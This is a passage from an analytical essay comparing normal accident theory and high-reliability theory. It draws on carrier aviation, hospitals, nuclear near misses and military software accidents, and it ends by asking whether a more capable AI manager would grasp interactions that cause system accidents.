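This partly answers Perrow's dilemma. The sailor's right to stop operations is valuable because stopping usually gives people time, although aircraft in the air keep burning fuel. Stopping helped the operators at Three Mile Island much less, since the chain reaction ended within eight seconds and they faced the hard decisions afterwards. An operator in that position needs authority to improvise, which is riskier to give than authority to stop.

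By April 1987, the Enterprise's arresting gear had handled 250,000 landings, which required about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced chiefs thought six or seven serious errors had happened across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences.

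That estimate relies on memory. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the listeners saved an aircraft and how often the setting was already right. The Navy had also anticipated wrong settings, and an accident caused by one would be what Perrow called a component failure accident. The figures are good evidence that overlapping checks can make such accidents rare, but we can learn little from them about accidents that nobody foresaw.

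### The accident record

The Navy's most serious category of accident, the Class A mishap, includes any accident that kills or permanently disables someone or costs more than a set amount, which Leavitt (2018) gave as $2 million in testimony to Congress. The rates below cover naval flying from land bases as well as carriers, so they only roughly indicate carrier safety. The two earliest rates come from Naval Safety Command, the 1975 and 1997 rates from Mehuron's *New Flight Safety Record*, and the latest from Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015).

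| Year | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Forces counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | Naval aviation, outside combat | Naval Safety Command |
| 1953 | 51.2 | Naval aviation | Naval Safety Command |
| 1975 | 7.3 | Navy and Marine Corps | Mehuron |
| 1997 | 1.9 | Navy and Marine Corps | Mehuron |
| 2013 | 0.48 | Navy, crewed aircraft | Navy Times |

In 1945, accidents outside combat destroyed 6,497 aircraft and killed 3,171 pilots and aircrew. Most of the improvement since then came before the Berkeley researchers arrived in the mid-1980s. During those decades the Navy introduced angled flight decks, jet aircraft, lenses to guide pilots down, and radar that let controllers on the ship direct the approach. Equipment and central control must have contributed to the improvement, but the crews' way of working changed along with them, so we can't tell from the accident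 rates how much each contributed.

The recent record is less steady. The 2013 rate reflects only four mishaps. The Navy had 14 the following year, a rate of about 1.7 if it flew the same number of hours. Leavitt told Congress that the Navy's rate had stayed fairly constant over ten years. He also reported that Class A mishaps killed 53 people in the Navy and Marine Corps between fiscal 2013 and 2017. Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* reports 16 mishaps in fiscal 2021, twice as many as two years earlier, though some accidents counted as Class A only because aircraft parts had become more expensive. The Navy's rate in 2025 was the highest in 11 years (Everstine, 2025, *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*). Naval flying has become far safer than it was, but the Navy still cannot take the absence of accidents for granted.

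### The five practices

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld tried to explain what people in reliable organizations do from moment to moment. They identified five practices that together produce what they called collective mindfulness, meaning that a group notices small details and can act on them. Partly in response to Perrow, they argued that people who work this way understand a complex system better and can loosen its coupling, so the design does not entirely fix a system's complexity and coupling.

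Preoccupation with failure means treating every lapse or near miss as a possible sign of trouble elsewhere. People also distrust long periods of success, which can make them complacent. Managers encourage honesty about mistakes, and the 1999 paper describes an engineer who received champagne for admitting an expensive one. Preoccupation with failure helps people find unnoticed faults, like the closed emergency valves at Three Mile Island. However, Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* warns that constant unease is hard to sustain. It also causes interruptions, since a crew that stops for every suspicious sign will often find nothing wrong. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* adds that people may lack access to the information they need to notice a failure.

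Reluctance to simplify is mainly meant to prevent wrong diagnoses. People keep more than one explanation in mind, bring in colleagues who see the problem differently, and check one another's conclusions. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* adds that these organizations are often suspicious of first impressions. This might have helped the crew at Three Mile Island, where the idea of closing the backup valve may have come from someone who had not shared the crew's first diagnosis. But a crew with two minutes to act does not have time to argue over many explanations.

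Sensitivity to operations means keeping a shared, current picture of the work, as the listeners do during a carrier landing. It lets people correct a small deviation before it combines with another. Roberts reports that carriers used twenty kinds of communication device for this, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice. The practice takes attention away from other work, and everyone has to accept critical scrutiny from others. It also depends on what the equipment can show. At Three Mile Island, more attention would not have made up for the missing water gauge.

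Some failures will surprise people however careful they are, and commitment to resilience means preparing to contain and recover from them. Crews practise assessing unfamiliar situations quickly, and people with useful knowledge form temporary groups to deal with a problem and disband when it is over. On aircraft carriers, some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over from a unit that fails, and many officers learn jobs they may never need to do. The organization has to pay for the staff and training this slack requires even when nothing goes wrong. Of the five practices, resilience is the most directly relevant to Perrow's system accidents, because it does not require anyone to have predicted the failure.

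The fifth practice is deference to expertise, originally called "underspecification of structures". Lichtner and Westbrook define it in *Collective Mindfulness and Processes of Sensemaking* as letting the people with greater expertise handle a problem whatever their rank. It helps when junior staff know of a danger that their superiors have not acted on, as with the warning that Babcock and Wilcox never sent. Senior people have to give up some control while remaining responsible for the result. They also need to know who the expert is, which is easier in a crew that has trained together than among strangers.

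In a later book with Sutcliffe, Weick described troubled organizations that lacked all five practices. These organizations overlooked small failures, accepted simple diagnoses, took frontline work for granted, treated recovery as routine, and had experts defer to people in authority. The comparison illustrates the practices, but it is weak evidence that they prevent accidents, because few people look as hard for ignored warnings in organizations where nothing went wrong.

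### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals have deliberately adopted these ideas, and they harm patients often enough for researchers to count the cases. However, few studies report effects on patient safety, according to *High Reliability* (2019, reviewed by its editors in 2024), a primer on the US government patient-safety site PSNet.

Some of the largest effects come from hospital nursing units. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) describes a study, co-written by Vogus, that scored units from 1 to 7 on how closely they followed high-reliability principles. Each additional point was associated with 25 percent fewer medication errors and 37 percent fewer patient falls. This is a correlation, so better staffing or a better manager could explain both a high score and a low number of errors.

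Errors are also hard to count. An earlier study by Vogus and Sutcliffe used reported medication errors, but preoccupation with failure is supposed to make people report more. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A hospital that becomes good at preoccupation with failure might therefore appear to become more dangerous. A fall in reports is also ambiguous, since staff may be making fewer mistakes or hiding more of them.

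Other studies followed hospitals that introduced a safety programme. The University of Mississippi Medical Center reported improvements of about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the measure. A regional health system in Canada reported fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after its programme began. Such results may overstate the programmes' effect, because hospitals often make other changes at the same time and have less reason to publish disappointing results. At the Veterans Health Administration, staff in 38 programmes used a tool based on high-reliability principles and stopped more than 128,000 potentially inappropriate medications, saving over $4 million. These figures show that staff used the tool widely, but they do not measure how many patients avoided harm.

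Results from a network of American children's hospitals support the theory less well. In a survey of 46 of them, 80 percent described themselves as approaching high reliability, though few said that highly reliable safety performance was a top priority for their chief executive. A follow-up study compared the answers with an index of serious harm to patients. A culture of safety was associated with less harm, but leadership, systematic process improvement and the overall reliability score were not. A single study can miss a moderate effect, and the categories it measured do not match the five practices closely. But if hospitals needed all the elements together, the overall score should have predicted harm better than culture alone did.

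Hospitals may also adopt the practices selectively. Researchers who interviewed staff at a Canadian children's hospital found that its programme was often aimed at nurses, and that the existing hierarchy led to piecemeal changes. Most interviewees could name measures that reflected preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations. Resilience and deference to expertise had progressed less. The slow progress on deference to expertise is unsurprising, because it requires the most from senior doctors and managers. Weick complained in 2012 that "high-reliability organization" had become a catchword, as though an organization could earn the title and then move on.

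Vogus and colleagues also cite research in which the practices reduced medication errors more in hospitals that made wide use of care pathways, which standardize the steps of treatment. That fits both the Berkeley view that good organization matters and Perrow's advice to make systems simpler. Neither the review nor the primer reports a randomized trial. The studies make it plausible that these practices reduce ordinary errors on a ward, but they do not test whether the practices prevent the rare catastrophes for which the Berkeley researchers first proposed them.

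### The conditions for high reliability

The Berkeley researchers did not claim that wanting this level of safety was enough to achieve it. In 1993 Rochlin listed six distinguishing features of a high-reliability organization, and several of them concern its environment. The organization must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating. It must also deliver the service people expect, and it cannot easily trade safety for more output. If safety or service gets worse, outsiders notice and criticize it almost at once.

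When the public will not accept failure, managers have a reason to keep paying for safety through years without accidents. Outside scrutiny also makes it harder for them to cut back quietly. Diablo Canyon, for example, faced regulators, lawsuits and local politics. Schulman and Roe consider public dread and regulation critical to reliability and think researchers have studied them too little. An organization whose failures stay private, or whose customers tolerate them, would not face the same pressure.

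The organization also needs ample resources, above all time to train. Rochlin and colleagues followed a carrier whose preparation period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, partly because the referees adjusted how they evaluated the ship, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers also suspected that a difficult combined exercise had contributed when the Enterprise, one of the ships they held up as models, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. The Navy's "can-do" culture made the problem worse because officers were reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

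Even a well-funded aircraft carrier compromises on safety. Rochlin and colleagues described how the Navy carried as many aircraft as it could because it wanted the ship to be able to fight, although carrying fewer would have made the deck less crowded and much less dangerous. PSNet, by contrast, presents carriers as a classic example of people who consistently make safety the top priority.

The final condition is stable technology. Carrier crews adopted a new method only after some unit had shown in the field that it was better, and in the 1980s operators with sophisticated radar still recorded data in grease pencil. This caution gave people time to learn how the equipment behaved and to pass on what they knew.

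The carriers had not always been so stable. When the Navy introduced jets and angled decks after 1946, crews had no manuals for combining them with existing routines and nowhere to practise except at sea. The 1953 accident rate dates from that period. Rochlin's list includes a reluctance to learn by trial and error, because one error might leave no chance for another trial, but the crews of the 1980s benefited from decades of trial and error by their predecessors. The researchers called the Navy's written guidelines a book of historical errors. They expected the Soviet Navy, then preparing its first large carriers, to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and to lose lives in the process unless it was remarkably lucky.

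## What the dispute is about and what the evidence shows

Carrier crews learned to fly safely partly from decades of crashes, but nobody can learn to prevent an accidental nuclear war that way. When the political scientist Scott Sagan began the research for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the United States had kept nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. He expected high-reliability theory to offer the better explanation, but changed his mind after studying the records.

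### Sagan's nuclear near misses

Sagan treated the two theories as rivals that make opposite assumptions about how organizations behave. Four of his contrasts appear below. The 2019 blog post *High reliability organizations* discusses his comparison and lists similar assumptions for the high-reliability side.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Priority of safety** | Leaders can put safety first and persuade everyone else to do so | Safety competes with output, budgets and careers |
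| **Redundancy** | Backups and independent checks make the whole more reliable than its parts | Backups add hidden connections and encourage people to take risks |
| **Culture** | Shared values and training let people act alone and still act correctly | Nobody can train people for dangers that nobody has imagined |
| **Learning** | People learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | People hide or reinterpret mistakes to protect themselves |

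Sagan's main case on redundancy was the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, on 21 January 1968. The base had a large radar to detect Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, it would not know whether the Soviet Union had attacked the base or the communications had failed, so the Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby whose crew could check which had happened. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. That day a fire broke out in the cabin, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium but did not set off a nuclear explosion.

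Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had crashed on the base. Headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as in a surprise attack. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, which was unlikely, sensors at the base would have reported it. The Air Force had sent the bomber to prevent a false alarm, but the crash could have caused a very convincing one because a single accident could cut off both sources of information, which is a common-cause failure.

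Sagan's summary, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why organizations that manage nuclear weapons are limited in how safe they can be. They are so complex that extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures. They are so tightly coupled that when one system fails, others quickly follow. Their members also have their own interests to protect, which limits how much anyone learns from an accident. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the evidence better, and he expected countries with new nuclear forces to run even greater risks.

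However, none of the near misses Sagan documents led to a war. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that readers can take his cases as proof of either luck or a robust system. The same is true of a 1979 false alarm that Ding (2024) describes in *Machine Failing*. Data from a training tape entered the missile-warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack. Perrow would point to the coincidence, and the Berkeley researchers to whoever found the mistake in time. Sagan's archives are good evidence that safeguards misfire and that people conceal errors, but much weaker evidence about how close any of these events came to war.

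### Do the theories compete?

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about Sagan's book. Perrow claimed that the book supported normal accident theory. He also welcomed Sagan's addition to the theory, an account of how group interests and power keep organizations from learning. La Porte titled his reply "A Strawman Speaks Up". He and Rochlin said they had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. They had asked how certain organizations do so well, not whether accidents will ever happen, and they denied that the two theories compete.

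Sagan's framing lasted all the same. Purcell (1999), reviewing *The Limits of Safety* for a military health journal, introduced the pair to doctors as "two opposing theories". The sociologist John Downer thinks this is misleading. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he argues that few researchers reject Perrow's logic when pressed, and that they mostly disagree about how many accidents it covers and how useful it is. Perrow himself says that his theory doesn't cover most accidents, so high-reliability methods can reduce those without contradicting him.

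La Porte and Rochlin were right that the two claims are compatible as stated, since some accidents may be unavoidable even if good organization prevents most of them. The theories still lead to different advice about a technology whose worst accident would be intolerable. Perrow would give it up, while someone impressed by the carriers might run it with very good crews. Choosing between these options requires knowing how low the accident rate can go.

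### What "inevitable" means

As a hypothetical example, suppose that hazardous plants each average one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation, at a constant rate, and that accidents at different plants are independent. If 400 plants run for 25 years each, they accumulate 10,000 plant-years, so the expected number of accidents is one. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent.

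Suppose the operators become ten times better at preventing accidents. The expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one to about 10 percent. But if the industry responds to this good record by building ten times as many plants, the chance returns to 63 percent.

Both sides can accept these figures. The Berkeley researchers could say that skill prevented nine accidents in ten, and Perrow could say that an accident is still likely somewhere. "Inevitable" in this sense describes many plants over a long period. Any one plant, even with the less skilled operators, has a 99.75 percent chance of finishing its 25 years without an accident.

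The same arithmetic shows why the accident record is weak evidence. All 400 plants would have a 37 percent chance of completing their 25 years safely at the original accident rate, compared with 90 percent at the improved one, so a safe record would be only weak evidence that they were well operated. To rule out the original rate with 95 percent confidence, the industry would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out more generally that a past without normal accidents never rules out one in the future. An accident-free record therefore can't refute Perrow's theory, but it doesn't support the theory either.

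The theories do differ over whether skill reduces every kind of accident. Suppose one accident in ten is a system accident that no operator could prevent. The tenfold gain in skill then leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one accident, instead of 10 percent. A second tenfold gain leaves about 10 percent, instead of the 1 percent it would leave if skill reduced every kind of accident. Such a limit would be hard to notice in an industry that still had many ordinary mistakes to correct, and would matter most in one that had already corrected them. Nobody has measured the share of accidents that skill cannot prevent, or shown that such accidents exist.

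### Measuring complexity and coupling

To test normal accident theory, researchers would need to agree on which accidents count as system accidents and which systems are complex and tightly coupled. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks Perrow's terms are too vague for this. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he also objects that the theory covers very few accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little guidance for policy. He argues that adding power and group interests, as Sagan did, replaces the theory instead of expanding it.

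Downer accepts that the theory covers few accidents, but replies that they form an important category that other approaches do not cover. He treats the normal accident as an ideal type, which can be useful even when people disagree about whether a particular case fits. He also thinks it is useful for policymakers to know that some accidents cannot be prevented, because the only complete protection against them is not to build the system. These arguments answer the complaint about scope better than the complaint about vagueness, because a government deciding which systems to avoid needs some way to identify them before they fail.

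Perrow acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He said he might have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, it would be no surprise that the systems he called dangerous had more of these accidents. He said a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not examined.

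Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous cell, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is lower on the chart but has always been dangerous. The comparison is not quite fair to Perrow, because his chart concerns system accidents and most deaths in mines could come from component failures. Leveson and colleagues also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow put in the safest cell, but he put chemical plants in the most dangerous one.

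Their objection to classifying whole industries is stronger. Engineers can design one plant with more slack than another, even when both use the same physical process. Perrow considered space missions tightly coupled, for example, while Leveson and colleagues say that engineers design spacecraft conservatively, with loose coupling. They suspect that he generalized too much from American nuclear power, which had largely used one basic design. They also question whether complexity and coupling are separate properties, as the chart's two axes imply. Engineers usually define coupling as how much parts depend on each other, and more dependence makes interactions more complex.

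Frederick Wolf tried to test normal accident theory statistically. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that very few tests had been done since Perrow's book appeared, and turned the theory's terms into quantities he could compare across plants. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he reported results for 70 American oil refineries between 1993 and 1997. He used the resources available to a refinery as an organizational factor connected with coupling, and found a statistically significant relationship between those resources and the refinery's reliability (p = .01).

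Comparing plants within one industry avoids much of the trouble with Perrow's chart, since all of them face similar hazards. But the result supports both theories. Spare resources are a form of slack, which Perrow would expect to help, and ample resources are also among the conditions the Berkeley researchers thought necessary for high reliability. A p-value indicates how surprising the result would be if there were no relationship, not how large the relationship is. To support Perrow's more distinctive claim, a study would have to separate system accidents from component failure accidents and show that good management reduces system accidents less.

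### Were the reliable organizations really complex and tightly coupled?

Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of high-reliability theory. They argue that the organizations in the Berkeley studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled, so their success does not show that anyone can run a system that is both.

In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling. They divided the sky into sectors that affect each other very little, limited how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers also had slack when the researchers visited, because in peacetime officers could delay or divert flights. In a related paper, three of the same researchers (Dulac and colleagues) conclude that the safety of such systems supports Perrow. They add that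 accidents are more frequent in carrier landings than in many other high-risk activities.

La Porte and Consolini provided some of the evidence for this criticism themselves. They wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". People lack such knowledge when a system is interactively complex. Unlike the people La Porte and Consolini described, NASA's engineers still did not fully understand why foam had been breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank for two decades. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each of which let it fly with a possible problem unresolved.

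The lack of coupling also explains why carriers can let a junior sailor stop a landing. The sky around a ship is usually fairly empty, so the pilot can safely fly around and try again. Leveson and colleagues compare this with a busy airport, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot can't see enough of the traffic to prevent this, so someone with a view of the whole system has to decide how to change the airport's procedures or runways.

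Leveson and colleagues also think the organizations studied had an unusually easy choice of goals. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft safe, unlike a chemical company, whose purpose is to make chemicals. Before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. SUBSAFE, which the US Navy runs to keep submarines from flooding, was the only programme Leveson and colleagues found that had successfully put safety first. In 45 years, no submarine in the programme had been lost because its hull failed. But flooding always ruins the mission too, so the Navy rarely had to choose between safety and the mission.

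A defender of the Berkeley studies could answer that the organizations partly created their own slack. Someone had to divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft spaced apart despite pressure for more flights. Weick and his co-authors had already argued that people can loosen a system's coupling by how they work. If so, the studies show how an organization can move out of Perrow's most dangerous cell, but they offer much less guidance to one that has to stay there.

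### Accidents in which nothing failed

Leveson and colleagues think that both theories confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never operates is safe but produces nothing.

Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. The software treated a signal from the legs as a landing, so it shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

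This is close to what Perrow meant by a system accident, except that he defined one as an interaction of failures, and here no part failed. His definition could be widened without much harm to the theory. The example is a bigger problem for redundancy, which the carrier crews relied on heavily. A backup helps when one part breaks at random, but if the specification is wrong, a second computer that follows it will make the same mistake. Redundancy can also make people overconfident. Managers launched the shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal, but the failure of one seal caused the other to fail too.

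Leveson and colleagues want engineers to begin with the conditions that must always hold for the system to be safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The engineers then ask who or what enforces each condition, from the equipment up to the regulator, and whether those in control have an accurate picture of what is happening. Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective ways to enforce a condition. Removing the hazard is usually better, for example by replacing a poisonous material with a harmless one. They accept Perrow's warning about complexity, but they think he gave up on design too quickly because he mainly considered solutions that add complexity.

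### Accidents caused by mistaken knowledge

Downer, by contrast, thinks Perrow underestimated how many accidents are unavoidable. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was flying between Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot strip of the Boeing 737's cabin tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant had been swept out and killed.

To prevent this, Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps around them, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and go no further. The design could withstand cracks of up to 40 inches. On the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than that. Engineers had not thought cracks could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections.

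They had good reasons to believe this. Boeing had pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for its service life, without producing a major crack. But the test fuselage was new and properly glued, and stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was built in 1969, had flaws in its glue, and had spent years in warm, salty air. No test can reproduce every condition of real use, and engineers have to decide which ones matter using the same theories that the test is supposed to check.

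Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technological assumption that was wrong even though there were good reasons to believe it. By Perrow's definitions it was a component failure accident, and so avoidable in principle, but Downer argues that it was as unavoidable as any system accident. He expects epistemic accidents mainly in innovative systems, even simple ones. They are also likely to recur until someone discovers the mistake, which makes them more instructive than normal accidents. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other in 1954, and investigators found only after the second accident that metal fatigue had begun at the corners of the square windows.

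Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, credits much of the safety of modern airliners to this kind of learning. Manufacturers investigated their accidents carefully and changed the basic design very little, so the lessons remained relevant. He doubts that engineers can make a new technology as safe through tests and models alone. He says organization can still greatly reduce accidents but never eliminate them.

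Downer's examples are less certain than his principle. The official investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, though the airline protested that it had followed the rules. Downer also suggests that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's designers relied on the best available estimates of how large an earthquake could be. He concedes that those estimates may have been out of date by 2011, in which case the accident was partly a failure to act on new knowledge.

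### Warnings and time

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that Perrow's central example was not a normal accident. He blames management for failing to act on what was known, and especially for failing to pass on information. Perrow wanted to shift the blame away from the operators, and Hopkins thinks a management explanation does this equally well.

The strongest evidence for Hopkins is the 1977 accident at Davis-Besse, whose reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* reports that for the first twenty minutes, the plant and its operators behaved almost the same way as at Three Mile Island. Then Mike Derivan, an operator, realized what was happening and brought the plant under control. His success shows that a person could understand this combination of failures while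 it was under way. It does not prove that a better crew would have saved Three Mile Island, because the low power of his reactor also helped.

A very similar sequence of events had happened at Davis-Besse eighteen months before Three Mile Island, which is also awkward for Downer's account of normal accidents. He suggests that the exact events at Three Mile Island might never recur even if the plant ran for another ten thousand years. If the combination was partly built into this type of reactor, investigators could learn from it, and the warning that the manufacturer failed to send would have been valuable. Perrow replies that a warning stands out only afterwards, but this is less convincing for this warning than for most, because it described an actual accident in almost the same equipment.

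Hopkins has not joined the other side, however. In *Issues in safety science* he calls high-reliability theory problematic as well.

In 2009 Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia argued in *Human Relations* that the two theories can be reconciled, because they appear to disagree only in that they cover different periods. High-reliability researchers study the long periods when people can still notice small problems and correct them. Perrow concentrates on what happens once failures have begun to interact and it is too late. On this view, management at Three Mile Island had eighteen months to prevent the accident, and the crew had minutes to understand it once it began.

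Perrow rejected the proposal. According to the rejoinder to him, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he insisted that normal accidents come from the characteristics of a system, whatever practices its staff follow, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on time. That is hard to reconcile with his own example of the Torrey Canyon, whose captain made his voyage more tightly coupled within hours by choosing a shortcut. The proposal is convincing about when people can intervene, but it does not settle whether enough vigilance beforehand could prevent every system accident. Its proponents also conceded that both theories remained hard to falsify.

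### Automated weapons

Researchers can compare the two theories using automated weapons, in which software does part of the operators' work. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied three accidents involving military software and one success. He found that each theory explains part of what happened, but that both leave out software development, when the military and its contractors made many of the important decisions.

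On 3 July 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which tracked aircraft and could automate much of the firing process, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

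Perrow's theory fits the short time available and the complexity of the system. It also fits one reconstruction of the mistake, in which the computer gave the airliner a new tracking number and soon reused the old one for an American aircraft landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude. High-reliability theory focuses on the crew, who had little experience using Aegis under such stress. One officer with a central role was reportedly so uncomfortable with computers that he stuck notes on his screen.

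Ding puts more weight on the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, sometimes in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and ended up screaming at his boss. The Navy reviewed the specifications in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the disaster never mentions RCA, the company that developed the system.

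The Army's Patriot air-defence system had similar trouble during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot missiles shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. These three incidents were a quarter of the system's twelve engagements in the war. The crew that shot down the British aircraft had about one minute to decide whether to fire. In the American case, nearby Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft probably produced false missile tracks, an interaction that would have been hard to predict. But the system had already struggled to tell friends from enemies in exercises, and nobody had fixed the problem. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information.

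He also describes a case in which the freedom to depart from procedure, which high-reliability researchers value, contributed to an accident. The captain of the destroyer John S. McCain had got used to running its navigation system in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. This removed safeguards and let crew members take over the steering from several places. In August 2017 they became confused about who controlled what, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker, killing ten sailors. The crew was exhausted and poorly trained, but sailors had long disliked the touch-screen controls, and the developers had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment.

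Ding's example of success is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built by repeatedly testing versions with users. When the growing number of flights overloaded the software, the developers fixed it within twelve hours. Ding admits that one 17-day mission can't establish a long-term safety record, and that a failure would have had milder consequences than a mistaken missile launch. His cases do support the narrower conclusion that users or engineers have already pointed out some of the dangers that surprise operators, and that an organization may find problems too late to change the design if it starts looking only when equipment arrives.

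Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, is more hopeful about what operators can do. In *Army of None* (2018), he treats the Patriot shootings as normal accidents but presents the Navy's Aegis community as closer to a high-reliability organization. In his account, the Navy learned from the Vincennes disaster, and crews now train intensively, decide in advance which tasks the system may perform automatically, and watch it closely when it does. This suggests that an organization can become much better at supervising an automated weapon after a disaster, even if the weapon remains complex.

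The Navy's later record does not show how much safer these reforms made it. Aegis ships have rarely fired at aircraft in combat, so the Navy could have gone many years without mistakenly shooting one down even without the reforms. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Both of the fighter's crew members survived.

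## Whether a more capable AI manager would understand the interactions

Software could have immediately done the subtraction that officers aboard the Vincennes sometimes did in their heads, and it could have kept up with the alarms that overwhelmed the operators at Three Mile Island. This is a reason to think an AI manager would have fewer accidents.

### The argument from competence

Perrow counted an interaction as complex partly because operators cannot immediately comprehend it. Complexity in this sense depends on the operator as well as the equipment. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, cite him for the point that a process which looks complex to a beginner can become linear with experience. From this, one can argue as follows:

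1. A system accident happens when failures interact in a way that nobody grasps in time.
2. Whether anybody grasps an interaction in time depends partly on how capable the manager is.
3. A more capable AI would grasp more interactions, and grasp them sooner.
4. Other things being equal, a system that it managed would therefore have fewer system accidents.

This holds for a fixed system with good instruments, whose behaviour follows from what engineers already know. Three Mile Island only partly met these conditions. An AI could have checked every second for the signs of lost coolant that the presidential commission thought the crew should have recognized. It could also have read every report that reached the NRC, including the one that described the danger, so Perrow's defence of the crew would not apply to an AI.

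But the AI would have lacked the same gauge and seen the same misleading valve light. If it had learned the job from the industry's manuals and specialists, it might also have learned to keep the pressurizer from filling no matter what. The plant needed better instruments and instructions whether a person or an AI was running it.

### Counting the combinations

Even a fixed and well-understood system may have too many possible interactions to check. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, and both numbers rise quickly as *n* grows.

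| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 41 billion |

Suppose an AI manager can check a million combinations of parts in the time available. In a system with 100 parts, it can check every pair and every group of three. In a system with 1,000 parts, it can still check every pair, but less than 1 percent of the groups of three. The accident at Three Mile Island began with four failures, and this manager could not check every group of four even in the smaller system.

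A manager that works a thousand times faster could check the pairs and groups of three in a system with only about ten times as many parts. A million checks cover them in a system of about 180 parts, and a billion checks cover them in a system of about 1,800.

These figures overstate the task, because most parts of a plant cannot affect one another and a sensible manager would not check every combination. Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing which combinations to ignore, and an AI with a good model of the plant could rule out nearly all of the 166 million groups of three. However, people have been surprised by combinations they had good reason to ignore, such as the cargo and the engine of the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis. In another way, the figures understate the task, because they treat each part as either working or broken, when a valve can also be half open and the order and timing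 of failures matter.

### What better reasoning cannot supply

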